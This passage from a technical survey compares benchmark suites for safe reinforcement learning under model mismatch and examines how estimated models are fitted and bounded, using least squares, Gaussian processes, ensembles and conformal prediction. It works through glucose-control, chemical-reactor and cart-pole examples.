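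Each safety limit in the suite has the form $c(x_i, u_i) \le 0$ at every step $i$, where $x_i$ is the state and $u_i$ the action. This is the hard limit from the start of the report with the sign reversed. For example, a ceiling at 1.5 metres is $z - 1.5 \le 0$. Testers can add limits on the state, the action or both. An MPC or a safety filter can use the symbolic form of a limit directly. The software also checks the limits at every step, so a tester can count violations by a learner that isn't given them.

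The tester can disturb the true system in several ways:

- by drawing the starting state at random;
- by drawing the masses, the pole length or the drone's moment of inertia at random;
- by adding noise, a constant shift or a brief pulse to the actions;
- by doing the same to the observations;
- by applying outside forces, such as wind or pushes from a second agent that learns to cause trouble.

Random masses create parameter mismatch if the equations still use the original values. Wind creates structural mismatch because the equations have no term for it. Observation noise leaves the dynamics unchanged, but a learner that checks its predictions against noisy readings could treat the noise as model error. A configuration file stores all these settings, so another group can repeat the same test.

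The suite can test methods with or without a model. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested a safety filter based on robust MPC in the suite and then on a real quadrotor. The filter needs an upper bound on the model error, which the researchers estimated by comparing the model's predictions with the true states. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis from the suite's developers, used the suite to test the constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer of learners without a model.

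The suite has grown since the paper. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, *safe-control-gym*, lists a three-dimensional quadrotor, optional support for a faster MPC solver, and Gymnasium in place of Gym. Version 1.0.0 came out on 21 October 2024, according to RepositoryStats' *safe control gym*, and was still the latest version listed in the Ecosyste.ms entry about two years later.

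Two of the suite's authors have since worked on *Crazyflow*, a faster simulator for small quadrotors (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026). According to its documentation (learnsyslab, *Crazyflow*), it supports both analytical models and models learned from data, and testers can add random variation and disturbances. A tester could use one kind of model as the true system and the other as the estimated model, which would give a structural mismatch without the tester having to invent one.

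### Learning on a system that changes

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including delays, safety limits and scarce data. The paper's Real-World RL suite reproduces most of these in simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

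They argue that a real system has no separate training and evaluation environments, so a learner must behave reasonably and safely while it is still learning. Unless they note otherwise, they score the same policy that collects the training data, whereas Tian and colleagues switch off random exploration before the final test. They also measure regret, the return a learner loses before its policy settles. Their position fits the single-life setting well, but their safety results fit it less well, because each run lasts 30,000 episodes and the charts show safety violations only after learning has settled, leaving out the harm done before then.

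The suite limits speed, acceleration and force as well as position. The cart must stay on a stretch of track and below a maximum acceleration, and the pole must turn slowly when it is nearly upright. The forces on the humanoid's head, torso and feet must stay within limits. Testers can make the limits stricter or looser with a single coefficient between 0 and 1. They can also include the limits in the learner's observations or just count the violations.

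Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against relying on a separate safety controller that steps in when the learner is about to do harm. A learner that doesn't know the limits may come to depend on such a controller, which is a reason to count a safety filter's interventions as well as its failures. They also tried combining the task and safety objectives by rewarding the learner for each limit it satisfied. Violations fell as the weight on this reward increased, but too much weight quickly made the learner worse at the task.

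The suite can change the dynamics by drawing a new value for a physical parameter in every episode. The cart-pole's pole has a default length of 1.0, and the range of possible lengths widens over four difficulty levels from 0.9–1.1 to 0.3–3.0. The values can be independent, or they can drift upwards and then reset, like equipment that wears out and is replaced. Learning was generally slower with wider ranges.

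The suite can also combine these changes with delays, noise and faulty sensors. On the cart-pole task, where the learner must swing the pole up and balance it, the learning algorithm D4PG scored 860 without any of these difficulties, 482 with the easy combination and 108 with the hard one. The mildest version of each difficulty alone left performance close to the best level. The easy combination changes the pole length by at most 10%, but it also delays both actions and observations by three steps, so the drop can't be attributed to the changed dynamics alone.

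D4PG's score on the humanoid fell from 934 to 103 in the easy combination, which sets the joint damping between 0.6 and 0.8. The default is 0.1, so if the published values are right, even the "easy" humanoid has at least six times the usual joint damping.

The Real-World RL suite supplies no estimated model. A tester could let the learner practise on a second copy with a different pole length, but would have to write separate equations for an MPC that needs them in symbolic form.

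### Costs without a model

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 paper, is a suite for CMDP methods. A robot must reach goals, push a box or press buttons in a flat area, and it incurs costs when it enters dangerous areas or hits obstacles. The robots in the original suite are Point, Car and Doggo. The layout can change between episodes, but in a comparison of several suites with their own, Yuan and colleagues list no variation in the robots' physical properties and no symbolic model for Safety Gym.

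*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym depended on software that was no longer maintained. It added robots, tasks with camera input, tasks for several robots at once, and tasks where running fast earns reward but exceeding a speed limit incurs a cost. In some newer tasks, a pair of robotic hands must throw and catch a ball without bending certain finger joints too far. Later releases, up to version 1.2.0, added more robots and environments, including a motor-racing track (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*).

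The developers also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them shaking. A robot with the same name can therefore have different dynamics in the two suites, so the suites' results are not directly comparable.

Both suites limit the total cost, and Ji and colleagues set that limit at 25 per episode in their comparison. Averaging over tasks can hide larger violations. TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, averaged 98% of the cost limit across the six speed-limit tasks, but its cost on the humanoid task was 2.38 times the limit.

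*GUARD* (2023) is a similar suite focused on robot locomotion. It includes its own versions of many safe learning algorithms and lets researchers customise the tasks. It reports reward, cost and cost rate, which is the cost relative to the amount of training.

None of these three suites comes with an estimated model. That suits research on how a learner discovers danger through experience, but a planner such as MPC needs a model. The tester would have to write one or have the learner build one from data, and the equations of a four-legged robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground are much harder to write than those of a cart-pole.

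### Sixty tasks with disruptions

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than sixty tasks from eleven existing sets and adds "disruptors". The learner may receive an altered state $\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t)$ and an altered reward $\tilde r_t = D_r(r_t)$. When it chooses an action $a_t$, the system may receive $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$ instead. The system's dynamics $P$ can also differ from the original dynamics $P^0$. The alterations can be random or chosen by an adversary, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

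This would be the two-simulator test if the learner had $P^0$ to plan with, but the suite doesn't set it up that way. Some of Gu and colleagues' tests come close. The learner trains without disruptions, and the tester then runs its policy with them. This is like practising on an estimated model before moving to the true system, except that the learner stops learning once the disruptions are introduced.

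The suite also doesn't let a tester change the dynamics in its nine tasks with safety costs, where only the observations, actions and rewards can be disrupted. Its overview lists changed dynamics or outside disturbances for only two of the eleven sets, one with walking and running robots and one with robot arms. A tester who wants to know whether a wrong model makes a learner unsafe would have to extend the suite.

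Gu and colleagues ran existing algorithms on some of the tasks, with three seeds for each test of a single learner:

- **Noise.** They gave PPO a simulated running robot and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. Its return fell quickly as the noise increased, especially if it had trained without noise.
- **Changed dynamics.** OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, earned much less on a four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied. It also did worse on a hopping robot whose torso length varied between 0.3 and 0.5.
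- **Safe learning.** On a two-legged walker, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to the actions or to the costs that the learner observed. The performance of CRPO, a safe learning method, fell quickly. A related method, PCRPO, held up better and sometimes did better with noise than without.
- **An adversary.** They asked a large language model to alter PPO's observations on the four-legged robot. This reduced the return more than random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. Interference every 100 steps did more damage than interference every 500.

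The gravity test is hard to interpret because gravity never drops below normal. In episode $i$, it is $14.715 + 4.905\sin(0.5i)$ m/s², which cycles between the normal value and twice that value about every 13 episodes. If the comparison without disturbances used normal gravity, part of OMPO's loss may come from the robot being heavier rather than from a failure to adapt. Gu and colleagues suggest that some disturbance during training may help a learner, but with only three seeds, the improvement in the PCRPO result could be chance.

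### Why researchers still build their own

The table compares the six suites on the three requirements.

| Suite | Safety limits | Changes to the true dynamics | Estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | limits on states and actions | masses, pole length, inertia, outside forces | yes, as equations |
| Real-World RL suite | limits with adjustable strictness | lengths, masses, damping, friction | no |
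| Safety Gym | costs for obstacles and dangerous areas | no built-in option | no |
| Safety-Gymnasium | costs for obstacles, areas, speed and joint angles | no built-in option | no |
| GUARD | costs | customisable tasks | no |
| Robust-Gymnasium | costs, in nine tasks | gravity, wind and body shape, but not in the nine safety tasks | no |

Many researchers who need a wrong model still write their own environments, partly because the suites consist mostly of robots. None of the six includes a diabetic patient or a chemical reactor, so Tian and colleagues could have taken only one of their four main systems, Cart Pole, from a suite. Small systems are also quick to write. The one-dimensional drone is a single equation, and making two copies with different masses is probably less work than learning to use someone else's software.

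A method may also need to be tested on a particular kind of mismatch. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a learned controller on drones whose properties change together under the researchers' own scaling rule. It compares this controller with two MPCs, one with a fixed, incorrect model and one that serves as the best-case reference. But the reference MPC also flies without noise or wind, so the gap between the two MPCs doesn't measure the harm from the wrong model alone.

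Gu and colleagues object that one-off environments can be too narrow or fit the proposed method too closely. A researcher who chooses the system, the limits and the size of the error may unintentionally choose a combination that favours the new method. Results from different papers are also hard to compare. For example, the pendulum tests by Cheng and colleagues and in the 2022 paper on control barrier functions used errors of different sizes. If one method broke fewer limits, it could be because the method was better or only because its model was more accurate.

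## How measurements become an imperfect model

The size of the model error depends partly on where the estimated model came from. Some researchers take parameter values from an earlier study that measured real patients or machines. Some fit a model during the test, using transitions from the system, each of which records a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Others set a parameter to a wrong value. A test can also combine these practices. Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, started with a pendulum model that had too little mass and no friction, then fitted the remaining error from data.

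### Where the glucose parameters came from

Tian and colleagues cite two papers for the estimated parameters of their glucose systems, without saying which paper supplied which system.

Hovorka, Canonico and colleagues (2004), in *Nonlinear model predictive control of glucose concentration*, developed an MPC for people with type 1 diabetes who are fasting, such as overnight. Their model divides the body into compartments and has separate parts for the absorption of injected insulin and of food. BiGlucose has the same parts, so this paper is probably its source. The controller re-estimated the model's parameters over time by Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior guess at each value and adjusts it as readings arrive. Of 1,674 glucose predictions up to an hour ahead, 95% fell in zone A of the Clarke error grid, a standard chart for judging glucose values, and the rest fell in zone B.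 Zone A predictions are accurate enough to guide treatment, and errors in zone B should be harmless.

That accuracy does not carry over to the benchmark. Tian and colleagues' estimated model has fixed parameters, the patient has just eaten 80 grams of carbohydrate, and the MPC uses the model to predict 200 minutes ahead instead of 60.

The other citation is *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics* (2022). Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji, two mechanical engineers, designed a controller that adapts to unannounced meals and studied it on a "nominal patient" who ate three times a day. In control engineering, "nominal" refers to a standard set of parameter values rather than a person. The abstract mentions no measurements on people. The simpler Glucose system probably got its parameters from this paper. If so, some earlier study measured the patients, and the values reached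 the benchmark through another simulation.

Neither estimated model was fitted to data from the true system. Tian and colleagues set the true system's parameters separately, following what they call widely accepted models. The model mismatch is therefore a difference between two sets of parameters, and it is more like the difference between two patients than like measurement error. That suits their dosing problem, in which the model comes from other patients' records. But the size of the mismatch doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the test can't show how many readings a doctor would need before a learner could safely start.

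### Models written down by hand

Tian and colleagues name no measurements for the reactor or Cart Pole. Their estimated Cart Pole model has a cart mass of 1.0, a pole mass of 0.1 and a length of 0.5, and the true system has different values. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses those three values for the true system and gives the learner a cart mass of 1.5, a pole mass of 0.05 and a length of 0.4. It also simulates a drone whose estimated model has a mass of 0.8 instead of 1.0 and no term for the wind.

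This practice needs no data, and the tester knows the error exactly. But engineers may make different errors. A cart is easy to weigh, so they are unlikely to overestimate its mass by 50%, whereas friction is hard to measure and easy to leave out. A method that works with the wrong mass might not work when friction is missing from the model.

### Fitting parameters by least squares

The standard way to get parameters from data is least squares. Suppose the model $f_\theta$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and $\theta$ stands for its unknown parameters. Given $N$ transitions, least squares picks the parameters with the smallest total squared prediction error:

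$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| s_{i+1} - f_\theta(s_i, a_i) \big\|^2 .$$

Squaring the errors stops positive and negative ones from cancelling and makes large errors count disproportionately more than small ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors also make the data most probable.

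Here is an illustration with invented readings. A patient's insulin is 20 μU/mL above baseline, and the patient receives no more. The excess decays at the rate $n = 0.2$ per minute, as in the true Glucose system, so $20e^{-0.2 \times 10} = 2.7$ remains after ten minutes. The laboratory reads 1.2 instead. The estimated rate is then

$$\hat n = \frac{\ln(20/1.2)}{10} = 0.281 \text{ per minute}.$$

The value in the benchmark's estimated model is 0.2814. The example shows that a single reading wrong by 1.5 μU/mL could produce an error of this size, although the benchmark's value did not come from this calculation.

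The total exposure to a dose of insulin is proportional to $1/n$, so a model with $n = 0.2814$ and all other parameters correct would underestimate the total effect of each dose by 29%. An MPC using that model would tend to give too much insulin.

A second reading helps. Suppose the laboratory also measures the excess after five minutes and gets 7.4, which is correct to one decimal place. No value of $n$ fits both readings exactly. Least squares minimises

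$$(7.4 - 20e^{-5n})^2 + (1.2 - 20e^{-10n})^2,$$

which gives $n = 0.219$, much closer to the truth.

The error in the estimate also depends on when the reading is taken. If the only reading were at five minutes and were 1.5 too low, the estimate would be 0.246 instead of 0.281, because more insulin is left then and the same error is a smaller share of it. After 20 minutes only 0.37 remains, so a reading 1.5 too low would fall below baseline, and no decay rate would fit it.

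Least squares returns parameters even when the model's equations are wrong. Those parameters fit the data as closely as the equations allow, but they may predict badly in states that the data did not cover. Tian and colleagues raise this objection to methods that tune the parameters of an MPC's model while the controller runs, since the mismatch may also come from neglected dynamics or from dividing time into steps. They keep their own estimated model fixed and suggest updating it as future work, though they see difficulty in adjusting all the parameters with only a few transitions from the true system. BiGlucose has more than 20 parameters, and each step adds one glucose reading.

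### Correcting a prior model with a Gaussian process

If the equations themselves may be wrong, it can be better to fit the error directly. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the true system as

$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is the prior model and $g$ is its unknown error. Each transition gives one noisy measurement of that error, the residual $y_i = s_{i+1} - h(s_i, a_i)$. Fitting a curve through the residuals gives a correction to add to the prior model.

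A Gaussian process does this and also provides a measure of uncertainty at every point. It relies on a kernel $k(z, z')$, a function that states how similar the errors at two points should be, where a point $z$ is a state together with an action. A common choice is

$$k(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(z_j - z'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the typical size of the error, and the length scales $\ell_j$ determine how far apart two points can be before their errors become unrelated. For a new point $z_*$, let $k_*$ be the vector of its kernel values with each data point, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between the data points, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted error and its variance are

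$$m(z_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(z_*) = k(z_*, z_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

With a single data point, and noise variance equal to 1% of $\alpha^2$, the formulas give the following.

| Distance from the data point | Predicted error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 of the measured residual | 0.10 α |
| one length scale | 0.60 of it | 0.80 α |
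| three length scales | 0.01 of it | 1.00 α |

Close to the data, the model's predictions follow the measurements. Three length scales away, the correction has almost vanished, and the prediction returns to that of the prior model, with the full prior uncertainty.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses the same formulas without a prior model of the physics, so far from any data its model predicts no change in the state. The paper's variance formula omits the matrix inverse. This is surely a misprint, because at the data point in the example above, with $\alpha = 1$, the printed formula would give a variance of $-0.01$, and a variance cannot be negative.

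The variance can tighten the safety limits. If a state variable must stay between $a$ and $b$, and the model predicts a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$, the controller requires

$$a + z\sigma_\mu \le \mu \le b - z\sigma_\mu .$$

The multiplier $z$ depends on the risk the designer accepts. For a 1 in 10,000 risk of crossing a single limit, $z$ is 3.72. If the pole in Cart Pole must stay within 12 degrees and the prediction has a standard deviation of one degree, the controller has to keep the predicted angle within 8.3 degrees. More data would reduce the standard deviation and let the pole lean further.

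Predicting several steps ahead is harder, because each prediction starts from an uncertain state. The recovery-based method replaces the true distribution at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. It allows the learner's action only if, according to these predictions, a simple backup controller could then return the system to a region known to be safe without breaking a limit on the way.

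### What the Gaussian process guarantees assume

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true system lies within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the prediction for every state and action at every stage of learning. To calculate a suitable $\beta_n$, the designer must know in advance a bound on how large and irregular the model error can be. The learner must also observe the whole state, which rules out both glucose systems.

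The pendulum experiment used $\beta_n = 2$ because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. The resulting intervals cover each state separately rather than all states at once, so the experiment had a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

The recovery-based method also assumes that a backup controller and its safe region already exist, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Its risk accumulates over an episode. In a test on a hopping robot, the tolerance was 1 in 10,000 per step, so the guarantee for an episode of up to 1,000 steps was only 90%. The guarantee also applies only once the model is well calibrated. Early in training, which is the period that matters most in a single-life test, the model was not well calibrated and the learner broke some safety limits.

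Exact Gaussian processes also become slow as the dataset grows. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. Approximations reduce the computing time, but many researchers use neural networks instead when they have a lot of data.

### Ensembles and control-affine models

A single neural network gives a prediction but no reliable sign of when to distrust it. An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starts. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so the spread of the predictions is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty due to limited data.

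Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, train such an ensemble on simulated walking and running robots before the learner starts work. Each network predicts the change in the state as a normal distribution with mean

$$\mu(s, a) = \hat f(s) + \hat g(s)\,a$$

and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ that depends on the state. The first term is what the system does by itself, and the second is the effect of the action. A model of this form is called control-affine. The effect of an action may differ from state to state, but in any one state, doubling the action doubles its effect.

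The form is useful for safety filters. Let $h(s)$ now be a function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Many filters require

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

so that the system can use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its remaining margin in one step. The filter searches for the smallest change to the learner's action that satisfies this condition. When the next state depends linearly on the action, that search is usually a simple optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step. Zhou and colleagues compared a control-affine model with a more general one on the cart-pole, and the average solving time fell from 2.51 to 0.38 milliseconds.

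Narava and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted state before checking the condition. Two details of the published method weaken this margin.

The first is that they average the networks' standard deviations but leave out how much the networks' predictions differ. Suppose one network predicts a change of +2 and another predicts −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages are a change of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Including the difference between the predictions gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.06$, about four times as large. The margin therefore may not widen where data are scarce, although widening it there is the main reason to use an ensemble.

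The printed formula also applies the margin in the wrong direction. The robots in these tests must stay below a speed limit, and subtracting a margin from the predicted speed loosens that limit by making the robot look slower than the model predicts. The software may well handle the sign correctly, but someone working from the printed formula would have to reverse it.

The ensemble also needs a lot of data. Narava and colleagues trained it on a million transitions and say that these should cover the states well. At one transition every ten minutes, a diabetic patient would need 19 years to provide that many. If the transitions come from the true system, collecting them may also violate the safety limits before the test starts counting violations.

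Zhou and colleagues need less data because they keep a prior model and fit only its error, again in control-affine form. They say that earlier methods often assumed the error depends only on the state. The wrong cart mass shows why that assumption fails. The cart and pole have a combined mass of 1.55 in the estimated model, but their true combined mass is 1.1. If we ignore the pole's reaction, a push of 10 newtons accelerates the true cart at 9.1 m/s² but the modelled one at only 6.5 m/s². This error disappears when there is no push, but a correction that depends only on the state would be the same with or without one.

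To represent the error, they calculate 100 features of the state, each a sine or cosine of a random combination of its variables. They multiply these by the action and a constant and fit the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights that stops the model from fitting the noise. The solution has a closed formula, and the matrix to invert stays the same size however much data the learner collects. But they point out that such approximations to a Gaussian process usually underestimate the uncertainty, so the safety margin has to be set in a different way.

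### The largest error as a bound

A simple way to bound the model error is to run the system, compare each prediction with what happened, and keep the largest difference. *Safety Filtering While Training* does this for its drone:

$$w_{\max} = \max_k \,\big\| x_{k+1} - \hat x_{k+1} \big\|,$$

where $x_{k+1}$ is the measured state and $\hat x_{k+1}$ the state that the model predicted one step earlier. The safety filter, which is based on robust MPC, takes $w_{\max}$ as the largest error it has to allow for.

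In simulation, the researchers started the drone in random states within the limits and applied random actions, and the largest error was 0.0205. For the real drone, they fitted a linear model to flights made without the safety filter, and the largest error was 0.1267. Much of that difference may come from the set-up, since the second model had fewer state variables and predicted over steps twice as long. The error is also hard to interpret because it adds metres, metres per second and radians together.

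The real-drone data contained many outliers, and a filter that allowed for an error of 0.1267 at every step would have been very restrictive. The researchers instead set the bound to the mean error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. This is practical, but it gives up the strict guarantee, which requires every possible error to lie within the bound. The data already contained an error two and a half times the bound. If the errors were normally distributed, about 0.13% would exceed the bound, or one every two 375-step flights. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the share could be as high as 10%.

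A later error can exceed even the true maximum of the data. If a new error is equally likely to take any rank among the $N$ errors already observed, the chance that it will be the largest is $1/(N+1)$. After 999 steps of data, the chance at the next step is one in a thousand.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction builds on this ranking argument. The tester collects $K$ past errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position

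$$r = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the bound, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and $\alpha = 0.02$, the bound is the 98th, or second largest. With fewer than 49, $r$ is larger than $K$ and no finite bound is available.

The method makes no assumption about the model, which can be arbitrarily inaccurate, but it assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally probable. A learner breaks this assumption as it improves, because it visits new states and updates its model, so later errors can differ from earlier ones.

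Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound as the errors come in. Zhou and colleagues apply it directly to the safety condition. At each step they measure how far the predicted value of that condition was from the true one, and they subtract the current bound from the next prediction as a safety margin. They replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a running value:

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \delta(\alpha^* - e_k).$$

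Here $\alpha^*$ is the target, $\delta$ is a step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. After a miss, $\alpha_k$ falls and the next bound is wider. After a success, $\alpha_k$ rises a little and the next bound is narrower. (The paper's text describes this last effect backwards, but its formulas are clear.) With a target of 2%, 49 successes are needed to offset one miss.

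Adding up the updates over $K$ steps shows what the method can promise:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k = \alpha^* + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{K+1}}{\delta K}.$$

As long as $\alpha_k$ stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the share of misses approaches the target without any assumption about the data. But this holds only for the average over a long run, so the misses could all come in the first episode, or whenever the system is close to a limit. Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee as a probability at each step. This is the stronger guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and it requires exchangeable errors.

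To keep $\alpha_k$ within a fixed range after many misses, the method must be able to make the bound infinitely wide. No action can satisfy a safety condition with an infinite margin, so the filter then has no action to return.

A miss doesn't always cause a failure, since the error may be on the harmless side or the system may be far from its limits. Conversely, a bound on one-step errors gives little assurance of safety when harm develops slowly. In the glucose systems, a model could predict each next reading well and still be badly wrong about a dose's effect three hours later.

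### Where the error comes from

A model fitted to data from a real system can go wrong for several reasons, even when the fitting method is sound.

- Noise in the readings doesn't always average out. Each reading is the outcome of one transition and the starting state of the next, and noise in the starting state makes its effect look weaker than it is. In a linear model with one variable, if the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, the estimated effect tends towards 80% of the real one, however many readings there are.
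- Slow sampling hides fast changes. In ten minutes, the true Glucose system loses 86% of its excess insulin. Someone who divided that share by ten minutes would get a rate of 0.086 per minute, less than half of the true 0.2.
- Hidden states make different situations look the same. Two patients can have equal glucose levels and equal trends while one of them has much more insulin still to act. A model that sees only the readings will predict something between the two outcomes, which may be wrong for both patients.
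- Data from other people describe other people. The records of a thousand patients could fix the average decay rate of insulin almost exactly and still say little about how far a new patient differs from it. Some glucose predictors adapt to each patient for this reason.

Hidden states can also make parameters impossible to tell apart. In the simpler glucose system, the delayed effect $X$ of a brief dose is proportional to

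$$\frac{e^{-p_2 t} - e^{-nt}}{n - p_2},$$

which doesn't change if $n$ and $p_2$ swap values. Glucose readings alone therefore can't show which rate belongs to the blood and which to the delayed effect. For a patient who starts at baseline, the swap is harmless because both versions predict the same glucose levels. It would matter to a doctor who measured this patient's insulin and used the model to interpret the result.

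### Why safe data leave the model worst near the limits

A safety filter or a cautious doctor keeps the system away from its limits, and therefore away from the states where an accurate model matters most. The simplest least-squares problem shows the effect. Suppose the outcome is $y = \theta x$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, where $x = 0$ is the middle of the safe region and $x = 1$ is the limit. The estimate of $\theta$ has a standard deviation of

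$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

With 100 readings at a distance of 0.1 from the middle, this equals $\sigma$. The prediction is then uncertain by $\sigma/10$ at 0.1 and by $\sigma$ at the limit. Predicting as accurately at the limit as at 0.1 would take 10,000 readings at 0.1, or 100 at the limit.

That calculation assumes the straight line is correct. If it isn't, more readings near the middle won't reveal the problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave their learner a linear prior model, which replaces the sine of the pendulum's angle with the angle itself. At 10 degrees from upright the error is 0.5%, which noise could easily hide, but at 60 degrees it is 21%. They note that most models are accurate locally and get worse as the state moves away from its target.

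Safe controllers also make it hard to learn what an action does. Suppose the true system is $s_{t+1} = 1.1 s_t + a_t$ and the controller always applies $a_t = -0.3 s_t$. In the data, the state then shrinks by a fifth at each step. The model $s_{t+1} = 1.4 s_t + 2a_t$ fits this data perfectly, but it doubles the effect of the action. The data can distinguish the model from the true system only if the controller sometimes departs from $a_t = -0.3 s_t$.

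A learner can reduce these problems by choosing its data well. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm takes its next measurement at the point in its safe region where the outcome is most uncertain, and it tries actions slightly different from those of its current policy. But the learner still has no data from outside that region.

In medicine the gap is likely to be wider. Doctors in a responsible study treat low glucose before it becomes dangerous, so the study's records contain few readings near 10 mg/dL, the lower bound in the glucose systems. Doctors also couldn't copy the simulated drone experiment, where the researchers measured the model error from random starting states across the allowed region. A test that fits its estimated model to data from across that region gives the learner better knowledge of the limits than a safe experiment on a real patient could.

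## How the error in the model is set and measured

In their four main systems, Tian and colleagues create model mismatch only by giving the estimated model and the true system different parameter values. They write that their method stays safe with mismatches of more than 60%. This is correct for the glucose parameter $p_2$ if the gap is measured against the estimated value, because the true value is 65% lower. Measured against the true value, the same gap is 184%. Because the percentage depends on which value is the denominator, the table gives ratios.

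| System | Parameter | Estimated | True | True ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | $n$, decay rate of insulin in the blood | 0.2814 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Glucose | $p_2$, decay rate of insulin's effect | 0.0142 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Glucose | $p_3$, strength of insulin's effect | 0.000015 | 0.000005 | 0.33 |
| BiGlucose | $k_{b1}$, strength with which insulin moves glucose into slower tissues | 0.0000758 | 0.00000911 | 0.12 |
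| BiGlucose | $p$, speed of glucagon's effect | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| BiGlucose | $k_{a3}$, speed of insulin's effect on the body's glucose production | 0.0118 | 0.0472 | 4.0 |
| CSTR | $\alpha$, in the side reaction | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| CSTR | $\beta$, in the first reaction | 1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Cart Pole | cart mass (kg) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cart Pole | pole mass (kg) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Cart Pole | half-length of the pole (m) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 |

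BiGlucose has 15 mismatched parameters, and the table shows the three that are furthest apart.

### Why percentages do not compare

By these ratios the reactor has the most accurate model and BiGlucose one of the least accurate. But the effect of a wrong parameter depends on its place in the equations. In the reactor, $\beta$ multiplies the rate of the first reaction, so a 10% change makes that reaction 10% faster. The other parameter, $\alpha$, sits inside an exponent:

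$$K_3 = k \exp\!\Big(\frac{-\alpha E}{T_R + 273.15}\Big).$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.05 multiplies $K_3$, the rate coefficient of the side reaction, by $\exp(-0.05E/(T_R + 273.15))$. At the feed temperature of 130 °C, this factor is 0.35 if $E$ is 8560, the side reaction's activation energy in the parameter list. A 5% increase in $\alpha$ therefore reduces the side reaction's rate by about 65%. If $E$ is 9758.3, the constant named in the printed equation, the reduction is about 70%.

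The first constant, 8560, is more likely to be the intended one. Tian and colleagues use the open-source toolbox do-mpc for MPC, and their reactor has the same constants as do-mpc's example *Continuous stirred tank reactor (CSTR)*, which lists 8560 for the side reaction. The choice matters more than one would guess from the two percentages. Suppose the tank is at 130 °C and contains 0.7 mol/L of A and 0.6 mol/L of B. With 8560, the change in $\alpha$ removes about 20% of the heat that the two heat-releasing reactions produce. With 9758.3, it removes only 1.5%, because the side reaction is already very slow before the change.

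In Cart Pole, large gaps nearly cancel. The true pole is three times as heavy as the modelled one, but the true cart is lighter, and the combined mass is 1.1 kg in both. Near upright, the pole's angular acceleration is roughly

$$\ddot\theta \approx \frac{g\theta - d}{l\,(4/3 - \mu)},$$

where $d$ is the push divided by the combined mass and $\mu$ is the pole's share of that mass. The denominator is 0.621 in the estimated model and 0.636 in the true system, so the model overstates the acceleration by only 2.4%. It predicts the cart's motion less well, understating its acceleration under a push by 15%, but the cart starts far from the ends of its track.

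In Zhou and colleagues' cart-pole, each of the three estimated parameters is within 50% of its true value. By the same equation, their model overstates gravity's effect on the pole by 19% and understates the effect of a push by 15%. This makes it the harder of the two tests of balancing, even though its largest parameter error is smaller.

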